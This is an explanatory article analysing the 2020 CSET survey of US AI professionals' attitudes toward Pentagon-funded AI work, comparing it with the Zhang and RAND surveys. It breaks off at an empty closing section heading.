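# The 2020 CSET survey of US AI professionals' willingness to work with the Pentagon

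## Why did CSET survey AI professionals, and how did it do so?

In spring 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, asked people with AI skills at US companies how they felt about working on AI projects funded by the US Department of Defense (DOD, or the Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025). It got 160 answers. The results came out that November in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, by Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020). The title quotes two respondents. One gave "cool projects" as the most convincing reason to take on Pentagon AI work, and the other gave "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine" as the most convincing reason to refuse it. Aiken, Kagan and Page note that these quotes represent the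 extremes of opinion, not their central findings. Most respondents were positive or neutral.

If the Pentagon has to get its AI from companies like Google, it depends on whether their engineers are willing to do the work. For a long time the Pentagon was the main funder and customer of technology with military uses. Private companies now lead in AI, and Aiken and colleagues write that the Pentagon's influence over the field's direction is shrinking. In 2015 the Pentagon opened the Defense Innovation Unit, with offices in Silicon Valley, to reach commercial firms. A year later it announced the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

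### Project Maven and JEDI

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The project was first meant to automate some of the work of watching drone video from the campaign against ISIS, using software that would detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said, in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon, and that the only way to build such a system was "with commercial partners alongside us".

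Google became one of those partners in September 2017, on an 18-month contract. The following spring its employees circulated a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, in which they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to promise never to build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures in April 2018, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, whose reporters pointed out that software for reading video could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. By June more than 4,000 people had signed and at least a dozen had resigned, and Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 with no follow-on. Those figures come from Bloomberg's story, which ran as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon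 After Staff Protests* (2018). (Aiken and colleagues also mention a walkout; Bloomberg's story does not.)

Greene's division was still pursuing a much larger Pentagon deal at the time, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud computing contract, worth up to $10 billion. Google dropped out of the competition in October 2018. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications.

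Microsoft went the other way. An unidentified group of its employees had urged the company not to bid, partly over lethal uses, as Defense One's *Microsoft bids on JEDI, declares commitment to DOD tech* (2018) recounts. Brad Smith, the company's president, answered in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018) that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and that a company which leaves the market loses its say in how the military uses AI. He added that staff who objected could look for other work inside Microsoft. DOD awarded Microsoft the contract in October 2019. (It never came to much: CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* covers its cancellation in July 2021, after a run of legal challenges.)

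### A deep rift or a "non-story"

A protest letter doesn't show how many of the signers' colleagues disagreed or did not much care, and by late 2018 commentators were making opposite guesses about this.

The political scientist Amy Zegart and the Air Force officer Kevin Childs wrote that the rift was "real, deep, and a long time coming" in *The Divide Between Silicon Valley and Washington Is a National-Security Threat* (2018), an essay that ran in The Atlantic and Defense One. They traced the rift to the small share of Americans who serve in the military, the different training of lawyers in Washington and engineers in California, and generational differences. But their evidence about the engineers was thin. It included a focus group of Stanford computer science students and an executive's remark that none of his company's engineers had ever seen anyone from the military.

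Captain Sean Heritage, the Navy lead at the Defense Innovation Unit, thought the reported rift between DOD and Silicon Valley was "really a non-story". In FedScoop's *DIU says the relationship between DOD and Silicon Valley is just fine*, he said that companies had been reluctant to admit to any tie with DOD after Edward Snowden's disclosures, but that more of them were now willing to do business with each new call for proposals. Peter Singer of the think tank New America also called the rift narrative "overblown" in Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense*, a news report on the CSET survey; Microsoft and Amazon had both gone ahead with JEDI bids despite employee objections.

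These people were partly talking about different groups. Heritage was describing companies, mostly startups, that chose to bid, whereas the alarm after Maven was largely about employees. A company can bid eagerly while some of its staff object, as happened at Microsoft.

Aiken and colleagues found three earlier pieces of research, and none of them could settle the matter:

- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, worked with the Copia Institute on a study of a small number of technology and security policy professionals. Nearly 80 percent of the participants rated collaboration between the two communities as poor or very poor. But the fieldwork dates from 2016, before Maven existed, and CNAS and the Copia Institute's *The Rocky Relationship Between Washington & Silicon Valley* defines the technology community by its fast-growing, disruptive organisations. That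 is a long way from a sample of AI engineers.
- BuzzFeed News surveyed technology workers in 2019, and 59 percent agreed that tech companies should work with the government on military projects. This is the closest of the three to the right question. BuzzFeed published little about its sampling or wording, so it is hard to know whom the 59 percent represents.
- Jack Poulson, a former Google employee turned journalist, as Responsible Statecraft describes him, analysed federal contracts from 2016 to 2020 and found no systemic divide. He worked from the government's procurement database and wanted to test what he considered alarmist claims by the country's top general and by corporate executives, as an extract in Acquisition Talk's *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?* (2020) explains. Contract records are good evidence of what companies sell. They are poor evidence of what the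 staff think about it.

That left room for a survey that put the question to AI workers directly and published its methods.

### Who received the survey

The team began with two focus groups, six people in San Francisco in November 2019 and nine in Boston that December, to get to know the population and refine the questions. It then built the sample in four steps:

1. Search LinkedIn for people who list at least one of seven skills: machine learning, deep learning, artificial intelligence, computer vision, natural language processing, neural networks or artificial neural networks.
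2. Keep the six metropolitan areas with the most such people, which were San Francisco, New York, Seattle, Boston, Washington-Baltimore and Los Angeles.
3. In each area, pick the companies with the highest density of AI-skilled staff within three size brackets: 10 to 500 employees, 501 to 10,000, and more than 10,000.
4. Draw AI-skilled employees at random within each company, and find their email addresses through online profiles and email-finder services.

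In the survey, an "AI professional" is someone who lists an AI skill and works at one of these companies. In the pilot versions, 81 percent of respondents said their job involved AI research or development, so roughly one in five listed an AI skill but did not do that kind of work. The survey leaves out universities and growing AI centres such as Austin and Chicago, and Aiken and colleagues do not claim that their results hold beyond the six areas. The sample also leans towards big employers, because data on companies with fewer than 500 staff were patchy and the team sampled fewer people from them. Sixty-two percent of respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees.

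The questionnaire introduced DOD partly in the department's own words, as an agency that provides "the military forces needed to deter war", and noted that its contracts can support both combat and non-combat uses. A critic of the Pentagon would probably have described it less favourably. The questions covered willingness to work on DOD-funded AI projects, reasons for and against, trust in various institutions and past experience of defence work. The survey also included an experiment that varied the purpose of a hypothetical contract.

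### Why the number of answers changes from question to question

CSET emailed survey invitations to about 4,000 people between March and May 2020. The first pilot went to 300 of them and had a 5 percent response rate. Two more pilots, of 300 people each, tested a version with only five questions and several different invitations, and had response rates between 3 and 6 percent. The main survey went out in May with five core questions and an optional extension of 20 more, and had a 3 percent response rate.

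The published results pool all of these waves and include people who stopped partway. Of the 160 respondents, 28 percent completed only the short version, 42 percent completed the extended one and 31 percent left the extended one unfinished. So the core questions have many more answers than the rest. The question about general attitude has 140 answers and the experiment has 118. Many of the others, including those on benefits, downsides and trust, have about 75, so their percentages are based on fewer than half of the respondents.

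The main survey's general attitude question asked about "an AI project funded by a DOD grant or contract" and offered five answers. For the pilot respondents, Aiken and colleagues substituted a question about working on DOD contracts at a company, which did not mention AI and offered three answers. They report 90 answers to the first question and 42 to the second, for a total of 132, and do not account for the other eight respondents.

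### The low response rate

The response rate was 4 percent including partial answers and 3 percent without them. Another 7 percent of the people contacted opted out, more than took part.

The low response rate was partly due to unlucky timing, since the emails went out as COVID-19 sent many of the recipients home to work. The population surveyed may also have contributed. Aiken and colleagues list recent surveys of AI researchers with response rates of 11 to 21 percent, but at least half of the respondents in each worked in academia, where people answer surveys more readily. They knew of no survey of industry staff on this topic with a reported response rate.

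The error from nonresponse is the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference in views between them and those who did. Because 96 percent did not answer, the error would be nearly as large as that difference. If the people who ignored the email were ten points more hostile to Pentagon work than those who replied, the survey would understate hostility by 9.6 points.

A low response rate does not show that any such difference exists. The Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for its 2024 survey on AI gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent, and Pew's polls are widely respected. But Pew draws on a standing panel of randomly recruited adults, 91 percent of whom answered that survey, whereas CSET emailed strangers once about the military.

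The team tried to find out why so few people responded. To test whether the topic was putting people off, it removed the references to defence and security from one version of the invitation. The response rate did not discernibly change, with each version drawing between 3 and 4 percent. The team also asked people who declined for their reasons. The few who replied said that they had no opinion, did not feel comfortable, had no time or thought they had received the email in error. Aiken and colleagues tentatively concluded that the low response rate may have more to do with the population surveyed than with the subject.

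The invitation test is weak reassurance. In a batch of 300 emails, the difference between a 3 and a 4 percent response rate is three people, so the test could only have caught a very large effect. It also measured only how many people replied, so it couldn't show whether their views differed from those of people who didn't. Engineers who despise the Pentagon might have been less likely to reply, or more likely because they wanted to say so.

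Respondents look much like the people the team set out to reach on the characteristics it could check. The match on location is reasonably close. The biggest gap is in San Francisco, which has 39 percent of the 3,995 AI professionals in the report's comparison but 32 percent of the respondents. Washington is over-represented by four percentage points, and Seattle and Boston by three each. New York and Los Angeles are within a point.

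With 160 answers, chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Company size also matches, but the comparison is with the mix of companies the team aimed for, which already had too few small ones. Neither location nor company size made a significant difference to respondents' attitudes, so a good match on them gives little protection against a skewed result. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that respondents and non-respondents may differ in their attitudes to DOD, which could skew the results in unpredictable ways, and they call the findings "only a first step".

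### A later summary with different numbers

CSET describes the survey differently in an undated post that compares it with a later one by the RAND Corporation. The post calls it "a 2019 CSET survey" with 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4 percent, while the 2020 report gives 160 responses, a 4 percent rate and emails sent in 2020. Getting 164 responses at a 1.4 percent rate would take about 11,700 invitations, nearly three times as many as the report describes. The post is clearly about the same survey, because it gives the report's attitude figures (38 percent positive, 40 percent neutral) and refers readers to the report for details of the sampling.

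CSET does not explain the mismatch in that post or in neighbouring posts in the series, and one of these, *Views of AI PhD Recipients on Resources to Build the Domestic Talent*, repeats the 2019 date. A CSET article about the findings gives 160 respondents, as the report does. The report's figures are preferable because Aiken and colleagues show how they calculated the response rate, while the post gives only the result.

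## How did respondents feel about Pentagon work, and what were their reasons?

Of the 140 respondents, 53 (38 percent) felt positive about working on a DOD-funded AI project, 54 (39 percent) were neutral and 33 (24 percent) felt negative. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

Strong opposition was rare. CSET's article about the findings reports that 7 percent were extremely negative, and Aiken and colleagues found that more respondents were extremely positive than extremely negative. But only the 90 people who answered the main survey's version of the question could choose "extremely", so 7 percent is about six people.

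The headline figures pool those 90 answers with 42 pilot answers to the three-point question about DOD contracts in general. The two questions aren't quite equivalent. Someone with mild reservations could pick "somewhat negative" in the main survey but had to choose between "negative" and "neutral" in the pilot. Someone could also be happy to work on Pentagon contracts in general but object to AI projects, or the reverse. These differences probably don't matter much. If the pilot wording raised the positive share by 10 points among the people who saw it, the pooled figure would be about 3 points too high.

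### How uncertain the headline is

In the survey, 38 percent of respondents were positive about Pentagon work and 24 percent were negative. Given sampling error alone, the positive share could be anywhere from about 30 to 46 percent, and the negative share from roughly 17 to 31 percent. The 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the survey is only just large enough to show that the positive group is bigger.

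Those margins do not account for the 96 percent of people who did not answer. If half of them feel negative about Pentagon work, the true negative share would be 0.04 × 24 + 0.96 × 50, or about 49 percent. If only a tenth do, it would be about 11 percent. Both assumptions are arbitrary, but the survey's answers contribute only about one percentage point to each total.

The summary by Aiken and colleagues is that most AI professionals are "positive or neutral", and Axios reported the result in the same words. That describes 107 of the 140 people, or 76 percent. It is equally true that most are neutral or negative, which describes 87 people, or 62 percent. (The figure has also drifted a little in retelling. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley should fight its stigma against military work* gives 78 percent as positive or neutral, probably from adding 38 to the "nearly 40 percent" in CSET's summary.)

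Whether to group neutral respondents with positive ones depends on the question. Aiken and colleagues were testing the claim of widespread refusal, so the grouping is reasonable for their purpose, since a neutral engineer presumably wouldn't resign over a contract. A Pentagon recruiter who needs people to choose defence work over a well-paid commercial job should be more careful, because only 38 percent expressed any enthusiasm. Aiken told FedScoop that "a pretty significant chunk" of the industry felt strongly about not working with DOD, though not enough to justify the narrative of a rift.

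It is also unclear how many of the neutral respondents had an opinion at all. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked members of the British public about low-profile subjects such as nanotechnology and the European Commission, then asked everyone who had picked "neither/nor" what they meant. They found that the vast majority had no opinion and had used the middle answer as a face-saving way to say "I don't know".

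CSET's main survey used the same kind of middle answer, "neither negative nor positive". AI professionals have probably thought more about their own careers than most Britons have about nanotechnology, so the problem may be milder here. Still, respondents who knew less about DOD tended to be neutral, and 59 percent were not at all familiar with any specific DOD-funded AI project. Some of the 54 neutral respondents may have been undecided, so a real project could sway them either way.

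### Reasons to take the work

The survey asked about reasons twice, first in an open question and then with a list. The two methods gave different pictures.

In their own words, about 65 percent of respondents named doing good as the most convincing reason to work on a DOD-funded AI project. Most often they meant good for the country, such as "helping protect my country and its citizens", but some meant good for humanity or for science. One pointed out that the internet and GPS came out of DOD-funded basic research. Forty percent named research and funding opportunities, including access to unusual datasets and money for work with no immediate commercial use. (Some people gave both kinds of reason.)

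When the same people chose reasons from a list, they picked interesting problems most often, and most of those who picked it and ranked their choices ranked it first. Access to unique resources was the second most common choice, also picked by a majority. Civic duty and the chance to influence DOD were each picked by just under half.

Aiken and colleagues offer two explanations. The list may have been too narrow, since it had no option for advancing scientific knowledge or doing research with a wide impact, both of which respondents mentioned in their open answers. Alternatively, people may think of doing good first, but find interesting problems and resources more compelling once they see them on a list.

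Both are plausible, and lists are known to have large effects of this kind. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 presidential election in which 58 percent chose the economy from a list as the issue that mattered most to their vote, while 35 percent named it when asked without a list. CSET asked people to tick everything that applied. Pew generally avoids that format because its research found that asking for a yes or no on each item tends to be more accurate.

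The wording of CSET's two questions may also have contributed to the difference. In the open question, CSET noted that people give different reasons for wanting to do DOD work and asked which one the respondent found "most convincing". With the list, it asked for the "most personally compelling benefits". Someone can find national defence a convincing argument in general and still be drawn to a particular job by the problems they would work on. If that is what happened, the two results don't conflict, and the list is probably the better guide to what would attract someone to a job. Aiken stressed the list result to Axios, calling cutting-edge research on complex problems the biggest draw.

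Respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work and those who felt negative picked different benefits. Half of the positive respondents chose advancing DOD's mission, and none of the negative ones did. Positive respondents were also much more likely to choose funding. Civic duty was the only benefit on which the two groups did not differ significantly. They may still value it differently, because with only 34 positive and 17 negative respondents, the comparison could detect only a large gap.

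### Reasons to refuse it

The two methods gave much more similar results for the reasons against Pentagon work. Fifty-nine percent cited harm when answering in their own words, and discomfort with how DOD would use the work was the most common choice from the list. Most people who chose that reason and ranked their choices ranked it first.

In open answers about harm, some respondents objected to killing in general. Others named autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or a lack of safety protocols, and some objected only to combat or offensive uses. One respondent assumed at the outset that DOD would use the work for purposes they disagreed with, and would need convincing that a given project sat in one of the department's harmless "nooks and crannies". Seven people saw no convincing reason to refuse. Only two mentioned the first Trump administration, then in office, so dislike of it does not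 seem to explain much of the opposition, at least as respondents described it.

After harm, the most common objections were practical ones about limits on publishing, paperwork, security clearances and underfunded projects. Few respondents chose low prestige or negative reactions from colleagues. This is mildly surprising given the attention to employee protests, although people may not like to admit that they care what colleagues think.

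Practical complaints came mostly from respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work. Clearance requirements and under-resourced projects were each a compelling downside for only one of the 17 negative respondents (6 percent). Negative respondents overwhelmingly chose discomfort with DOD's use of the work, and they chose disagreement with its mission far more often than positive respondents, only one of whom did so.

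So less paperwork might well make Pentagon projects more attractive to people who would consider them anyway, but it seems unlikely to win over the opponents. (They may dislike paperwork as much as anyone. A person who has ruled out a job has little reason to complain about its forms.)

### What would make people more willing

Next, the survey offered nine changes that might increase a person's willingness to work on a DOD AI contract or grant. The question got 133 answers, including those of all 53 positive and 33 negative respondents. The most popular answers were:

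- The ability to provide a global benefit, with humanitarian relief as the example. This came first among positive and negative respondents alike, and most people who chose it thought it would increase their willingness "a lot".
- Funding for basic research only, which a majority chose. In the pilot, too, respondents were more positive about DOD grants for basic research than for applied research.
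- Defensive rather than offensive applications, a stronger DOD commitment to safety and security, and a stronger commitment on privacy and bias. Each of these got just over 40 percent.

Fewer people chose collaboration with US allies, looser publication rules or a greater threat from foreign adversaries.

Positive and negative respondents differed significantly on two of the nine factors. A greater foreign threat would make 40 percent of positive respondents more willing, compared with 9 percent of negative ones. Administrative or other non-combat work would make 45 percent of negative respondents more willing, compared with 25 percent of positive ones.

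With only 33 negative respondents, 9 percent is three people and 45 percent is fifteen. The gap on foreign threats is about 30 points, and probably at least 14 after allowing for sampling error. The gap on non-combat work is about 21 points, but the true figure could be anything from almost zero to a little over 40.

The pattern makes some sense, because someone who objects to how the military uses force is unlikely to be reassured by hearing that it may soon need to use more. If the pattern holds up, warnings about China would mainly motivate people who already favored working with the Pentagon.

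These answers also don't measure whether respondents would accept the work, and surveying more people would not change that. The question asked what would *increase* willingness, so a firm opponent could truthfully tick a factor that would make them slightly less opposed and still turn the job down. To find out whether people would accept a particular project, researchers have to describe it and ask, as CSET did in its experiment.

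### DOD's ethical principles

In February 2020, shortly before the first survey emails went out, DOD adopted five principles for its use of AI in combat and elsewhere. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under these principles, DOD should, for example, take steps to minimise unintended bias, test systems throughout their life and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, speculated that Project Maven might have turned out differently if the principles had existed three years earlier.

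The survey only weakly supports this idea. Sixty-seven percent of respondents were not at all familiar with the principles. Every respondent received a link to them and a question about whether their adoption changed the respondent's willingness to work on DOD AI projects. More than half of the 72 people who answered reported no change, and almost all of the others were more willing.

The principles are useful to the Pentagon if they make a sizeable minority more willing to work with it and almost nobody less willing. But respondents reported this change moments after the survey had pointed them to the principles, and saying they were more willing is very different from accepting a job. The principles also could not have had much effect on the industry while two-thirds of these respondents had never come across them.

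It isn't clear how much the principles still matter. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) said that it must use models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. It also ordered its AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memo, which does not mention the five principles.

### Who was more positive

Three things went with a more positive view of DOD-funded AI projects:

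- **Experience.** Respondents who reported having worked for an organisation with DOD-funded work were more positive, especially if they had worked on the project themselves. Just over half had worked for such an organisation, and 27 percent had been directly involved.
- **Familiarity.** People who knew specific DOD AI projects well were more positive.
- **Political trust.** So were people with high trust in the US government. Thirty-one percent of respondents trusted it to do what is right most or all of the time, compared with 17 percent of the public in a 2019 Pew survey.

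Aiken and colleagues are inconsistent about respondents who know little about DOD. They describe this group as tending to be neutral in their findings section, but as tending to be more negative in their conclusion. The findings section is probably more reliable because it reports the comparison directly.

These results don't show that contact with DOD makes people like it, as Aiken acknowledged to FedScoop. People who dislike the military presumably avoid military projects. Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, suggested in his summary of the survey that people who do such work for long enough may come to see it as normal, even if it has ethical drawbacks.

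Attitudes did not differ significantly by company size or between the East and West Coasts. The coastal result is some evidence against a specifically Californian hostility to the Pentagon. But with around 140 respondents split between the coasts, a gap in the share with positive views would have to reach about 16 points to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

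Political interest, citizenship and type of work made no significant difference to respondents' attitudes. There was some evidence, though, that people whose jobs did not involve AI research or development were more positive than those whose jobs did, and that consultants were more positive than engineers and researchers. If these differences are real, the survey's overall result slightly overstates enthusiasm among the people who build AI systems.

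Aiken and colleagues found from federal contract data that 63 percent of respondents worked at a company that had held a DOD contract since 2015. Surprisingly, these respondents were no more positive about Pentagon work than the rest. Aiken and colleagues say this is probably because many employees don't know about their company's DOD work or aren't involved in it.

The numbers fit that explanation. Of the respondents who reported experience at an organisation with DOD work, 56 percent had it in a past job. This implies only about a quarter of all respondents believed they were currently at such an organisation, far below the 63 percent in the contract data. Some of those contracts may have ended before 2020, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Only 17 percent of respondents always knew who was funding their projects, so some who would refuse Pentagon work may not have known when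 they were doing it.

### Trust in the military to develop AI

Respondents viewed working on DOD projects much more favourably than the military's role in AI. The survey asked 75 of them how much they trusted various institutions to develop AI in the public's best interests. More than three-quarters had at least a fair amount of trust in their own employer and in academia. The European Union and intergovernmental organisations came next. Only a minority trusted the US military, the US government or US technology companies, and most did not trust the Chinese government at all.

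In a 2018 survey by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI 2019), by contrast, the American public trusted university researchers and the US military most to develop AI. Fifty percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the researchers and 49 percent in the military, according to GovAI's summary.

The comparison is rough because GovAI asked about "confidence" and showed each person five institutions chosen at random from a longer list, while CSET asked about "trust" and had everyone rate the same eight. Small differences between the two surveys therefore mean little. But the public rated the military about as highly as the group it trusted most, while AI professionals rated it below at least four other institutions.

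Respondents didn't seem to dislike the armed forces in general. They mostly rated the US Navy favourably, and a majority had a favourable view of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds much of the Pentagon's most ambitious research. Many seem to have respected these institutions but still not trusted the military to develop AI in the public's interest.

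## Did willingness depend on what the project was for?

Aiken and colleagues gave each respondent one of five short contract descriptions, picked at random, and asked how willing they would be to work on the project. They described specific projects because people asked about Pentagon work in general may imagine anything from drone strikes to payroll software. In every version, the respondent's own company had relevant expertise and was considering a bid.

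| Contract | What the work would be | Respondents | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US humanitarian | Predicting extreme weather, for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| Global humanitarian | The same, with US allies, for global disaster relief | 26 | 81% |
| US battlefield | Augmented-reality headsets that make soldiers more effective, as part of US combat efforts | 19 | 42% |
| Global battlefield | The same headsets, with US allies, for global security | 27 | About 55% for this and back office combined |
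| Back office | Machine learning for DOD's back-office operations | 25 | See above |

"Willing" means very or somewhat willing. The combined figure for the last two groups was calculated by taking the 64 percent of all 118 people who were willing and subtracting those in the other groups, which leaves 28 or 29 of the 52 people in the last two.

Willingness did depend on what the project was for. When Aiken and colleagues pooled the US and global versions, average willingness was 0.9 points higher for disaster relief than for headsets, a difference significant at the 99 percent level.

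CSET also took the 64 percent as a sign that unwillingness is not the default among AI professionals. That is fair for this set of contracts, but the figure averages responses to projects CSET chose, and 40 percent of respondents read about disaster relief. A set with more combat projects would probably have produced a lower number.

### How big the effect was

Eighteen of the 21 people offered the US weather project were willing to work on it, compared with 8 of the 19 offered the US headset project. The gap is 44 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 17 to 70 points. People were clearly more willing to work on the weather project, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Two more yes answers in the headset group would have reduced it by more than ten points.

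Nonresponse is less of a problem here than for the survey's headline figures. The survey assigned contracts to respondents at random, so the five groups should contain similar mixes of enthusiasts and opponents, and the gap in willingness between projects can't come from people choosing projects they like. But the gap was measured only among people who answered the email. If many who ignored it would refuse any Pentagon contract, including them would lower willingness for every project and probably narrow the gap too.

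The back-office result is a bit surprising because office software is about as far from combat as Pentagon work gets. Average willingness was still 0.6 points lower than for disaster relief, a difference that is also statistically significant. Respondents apparently cared about more than whether a project was harmless. Improving back-office operations may have sounded dull to them, and they had named interesting problems as the top benefit of Pentagon work. The description was also vague about what the software would do.

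Some people seem to object to working for the Pentagon whatever the project. Eight of the 47 people offered a disaster-relief contract did not say they were willing to work on it. In a separate question, respondents who felt negative about Pentagon work rated a project's funding source as more important than positive respondents did (an average of 4.4 versus 3.5, or roughly "very" versus "moderately" important).

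### Why global scope made no difference

Whether a project was meant to benefit the US or the world had no significant effect on willingness, even though "global benefit" was the most popular answer when the survey asked what would make people more willing. Aiken and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the option's wording. It gave humanitarian relief as its example, so people who chose it may have been responding to the relief rather than the global scope.

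That explanation is probably right, but the experiment was a weak test of scope. The 5-point difference between the two weather projects has a margin of error of about 21 points. The global versions also added cooperation with US allies, so they changed two things at once. The headset descriptions differed in tone as well, since the US version mentioned "combat efforts" and the global version mentioned enhancing "global security".

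### What people would do if their employer bid

Respondents then said what they would do if their company bid for the contract they had read about. The most common answers were expressing interest in joining the project (36 percent), taking no action (24 percent), and avoiding the work (20 percent). Very few would consider joining a public protest, speaking out publicly against the bid, resigning, or threatening to resign.

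Responses here also depended on the contract. The most common response to the weather projects was to express interest, and the most common response to the headset projects was to avoid the work. Some people would also raise concerns with a superior, especially about the headsets. Interest in the weather projects was more common than avoidance of the headset projects. Aiken and colleagues took this as a sign that people are more willing to join work they like than to condemn work they dislike.

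The researchers also sorted the actions into support and opposition, and found that most of the actions respondents would consider were in opposition, for both the headset and back-office contracts. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the list had only two supportive actions but several hostile ones, ranging from avoiding the project to quitting. An engineer who would avoid a back-office contract only because the work seemed boring would be counted as opposing it.

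The low numbers for protest and resignation are mildly reassuring for an employer, but a small share of staff can still cause serious trouble. Google gave up Maven after a minority of its employees signed a letter opposing it. Quiet avoidance also harms a project if the people who avoid it are the ones best able to do it.

### What the contracts left out

The experiment changed the product along with the purpose. Someone might prefer weather prediction to headsets because they find it more interesting or know more about it, even if they have no view on combat. A cleaner design would have changed only the product's use, for example by offering one group weather prediction for disaster relief and another group weather prediction for planning air strikes.

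The bigger limitation is that none of the five contracts involved autonomous weapons, target selection or surveillance, which were among the harms respondents raised in their own words. Respondents were also more familiar with the international debate on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack, than with the Pentagon's AI projects. A headset leaves the soldier in charge and may help keep them alive. It seems likely that fewer than 42 percent would have agreed to work on an autonomous weapon, but CSET's data can't show how many fewer.

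### A survey that asked about autonomous weapons

In September and October 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers who had papers accepted at either of two leading machine learning conferences. The response rate was 17 percent. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. End use mattered a great deal, as it did in the CSET survey, but responses varied much more between uses because the list included a weapon.

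Zhang and colleagues also found respondents far more willing to protest, with 31 percent saying they would resign or threaten to if their organisation went ahead. CSET borrowed its list of actions from this survey and added the two supportive ones. The results aren't directly comparable because, as Aiken and colleagues explain, Zhang and colleagues asked only people who had already said they opposed the application, whereas CSET asked everyone. If a quarter of a company's staff opposed a project and 31 percent of those threatened to quit, that would be about 8 percent of all staff. In both surveys, the most common response among people unhappy with a project was to avoid working on it.

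Fifty-nine percent of the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' survey backed Google's decision to leave Project Maven, while only 24 percent of the AI professionals in CSET's survey felt negative about Pentagon work. The two figures are hard to compare because 80 percent of Zhang and colleagues' respondents worked in academia and the sample was international, so many of them had no particular reason to want to help the US military. Maven was also a specific project with an obvious link to drone strikes.

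### The RAND survey

The Pentagon paid for a larger survey of its own. It hired the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, at an estimated cost of $650,000, according to the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement* requesting approval for the study. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Office of Net Assessment provided the money. The department thought existing commentary on a divide between it and technology workers relied mostly on preconceptions and anecdotes.

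RAND collected 1,178 responses between December 2020 and April 2021 and published the results in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. Executive Gov (2022) reported that the respondents were Silicon Valley employees, software engineers at defence contractors and alumni of leading computer science departments. The Silicon Valley employees came from three companies, probably Google, Microsoft and Amazon, since Ryseff had proposed those three in *Study Recruitment Plan*.

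RAND described ways the US military might use AI and asked how comfortable people were with each. The scenarios varied in how far they were from the battlefield, how destructive the action was and how closely humans supervised the software. They addressed the issues that divide people much more directly than CSET's experiment did. According to RAND's summary of its findings, reposted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, respondents from the technology firms and universities were comfortable with a variety of military uses, but about a third of those at the three Silicon Valley firms were uncomfortable with lethal ones.

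Human control made a large difference. In its later comparison of the two surveys, CSET reports that 71 percent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without human supervision. AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a human also caused significant concern. Respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with uses such as auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters and intercepting unmanned weapons.

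That last example involves force, so these engineers' willingness didn't depend only on whether a use was peaceful or military. Nearly 90 percent thought military force was justified to defend the US and its NATO allies from foreign aggression, and more than three-quarters of each group considered China and Russia serious threats. Those views are compatible with not wanting software to decide whom to kill.

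RAND's sample was more than seven times the size of CSET's, which reduces sampling error but not bias from nonresponse. A CSET post puts RAND's response rate at 1.1 percent, which would imply that about 107,000 people were approached. The same post gives figures for CSET's own survey that conflict with the original report, so the 1.1 percent figure may also be wrong. RAND had assumed a 10 percent rate in the statistical part of the *Supporting Statement*, which also describes the planned sample as a non-probability one, recruited through targeted advertisements as well as email.

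RAND's draft invitation, from Ryseff, told recipients that the Pentagon was funding the study and would have access to the responses, although their names would stay confidential. This gave people who distrust the military a reason to delete the email. But the invitation also presented the survey as being about ethical issues and as a chance to influence policy, which might have attracted critics. I think the results are probably biased towards comfort with military projects, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

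### Why the surveys differ

Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from their different questions. CSET asked whether people would work on a project, Zhang and colleagues asked whether they opposed other researchers doing so, and RAND asked how they felt about the military using the result. An engineer might be comfortable with the Pentagon using AI to plan supply routes but not want to build the system, so the broad comfort RAND found does not imply that equally many people would work on such projects.

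The populations also differ. Zhang and colleagues mostly reached academics, while RAND deliberately included engineers who had already chosen defence work. Almost 20 percent of those engineers had served in the military, compared with fewer than 2 percent of RAND's Silicon Valley respondents.

The order of acceptability was the same across the three surveys. Respondents widely accepted disaster relief and logistics, were more divided over support for soldiers, and mostly opposed weapons that kill without human supervision wherever researchers asked about them. None of the three samples is good enough to establish exactly what share of US AI workers would refuse a given project.

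### Surveys since 2022

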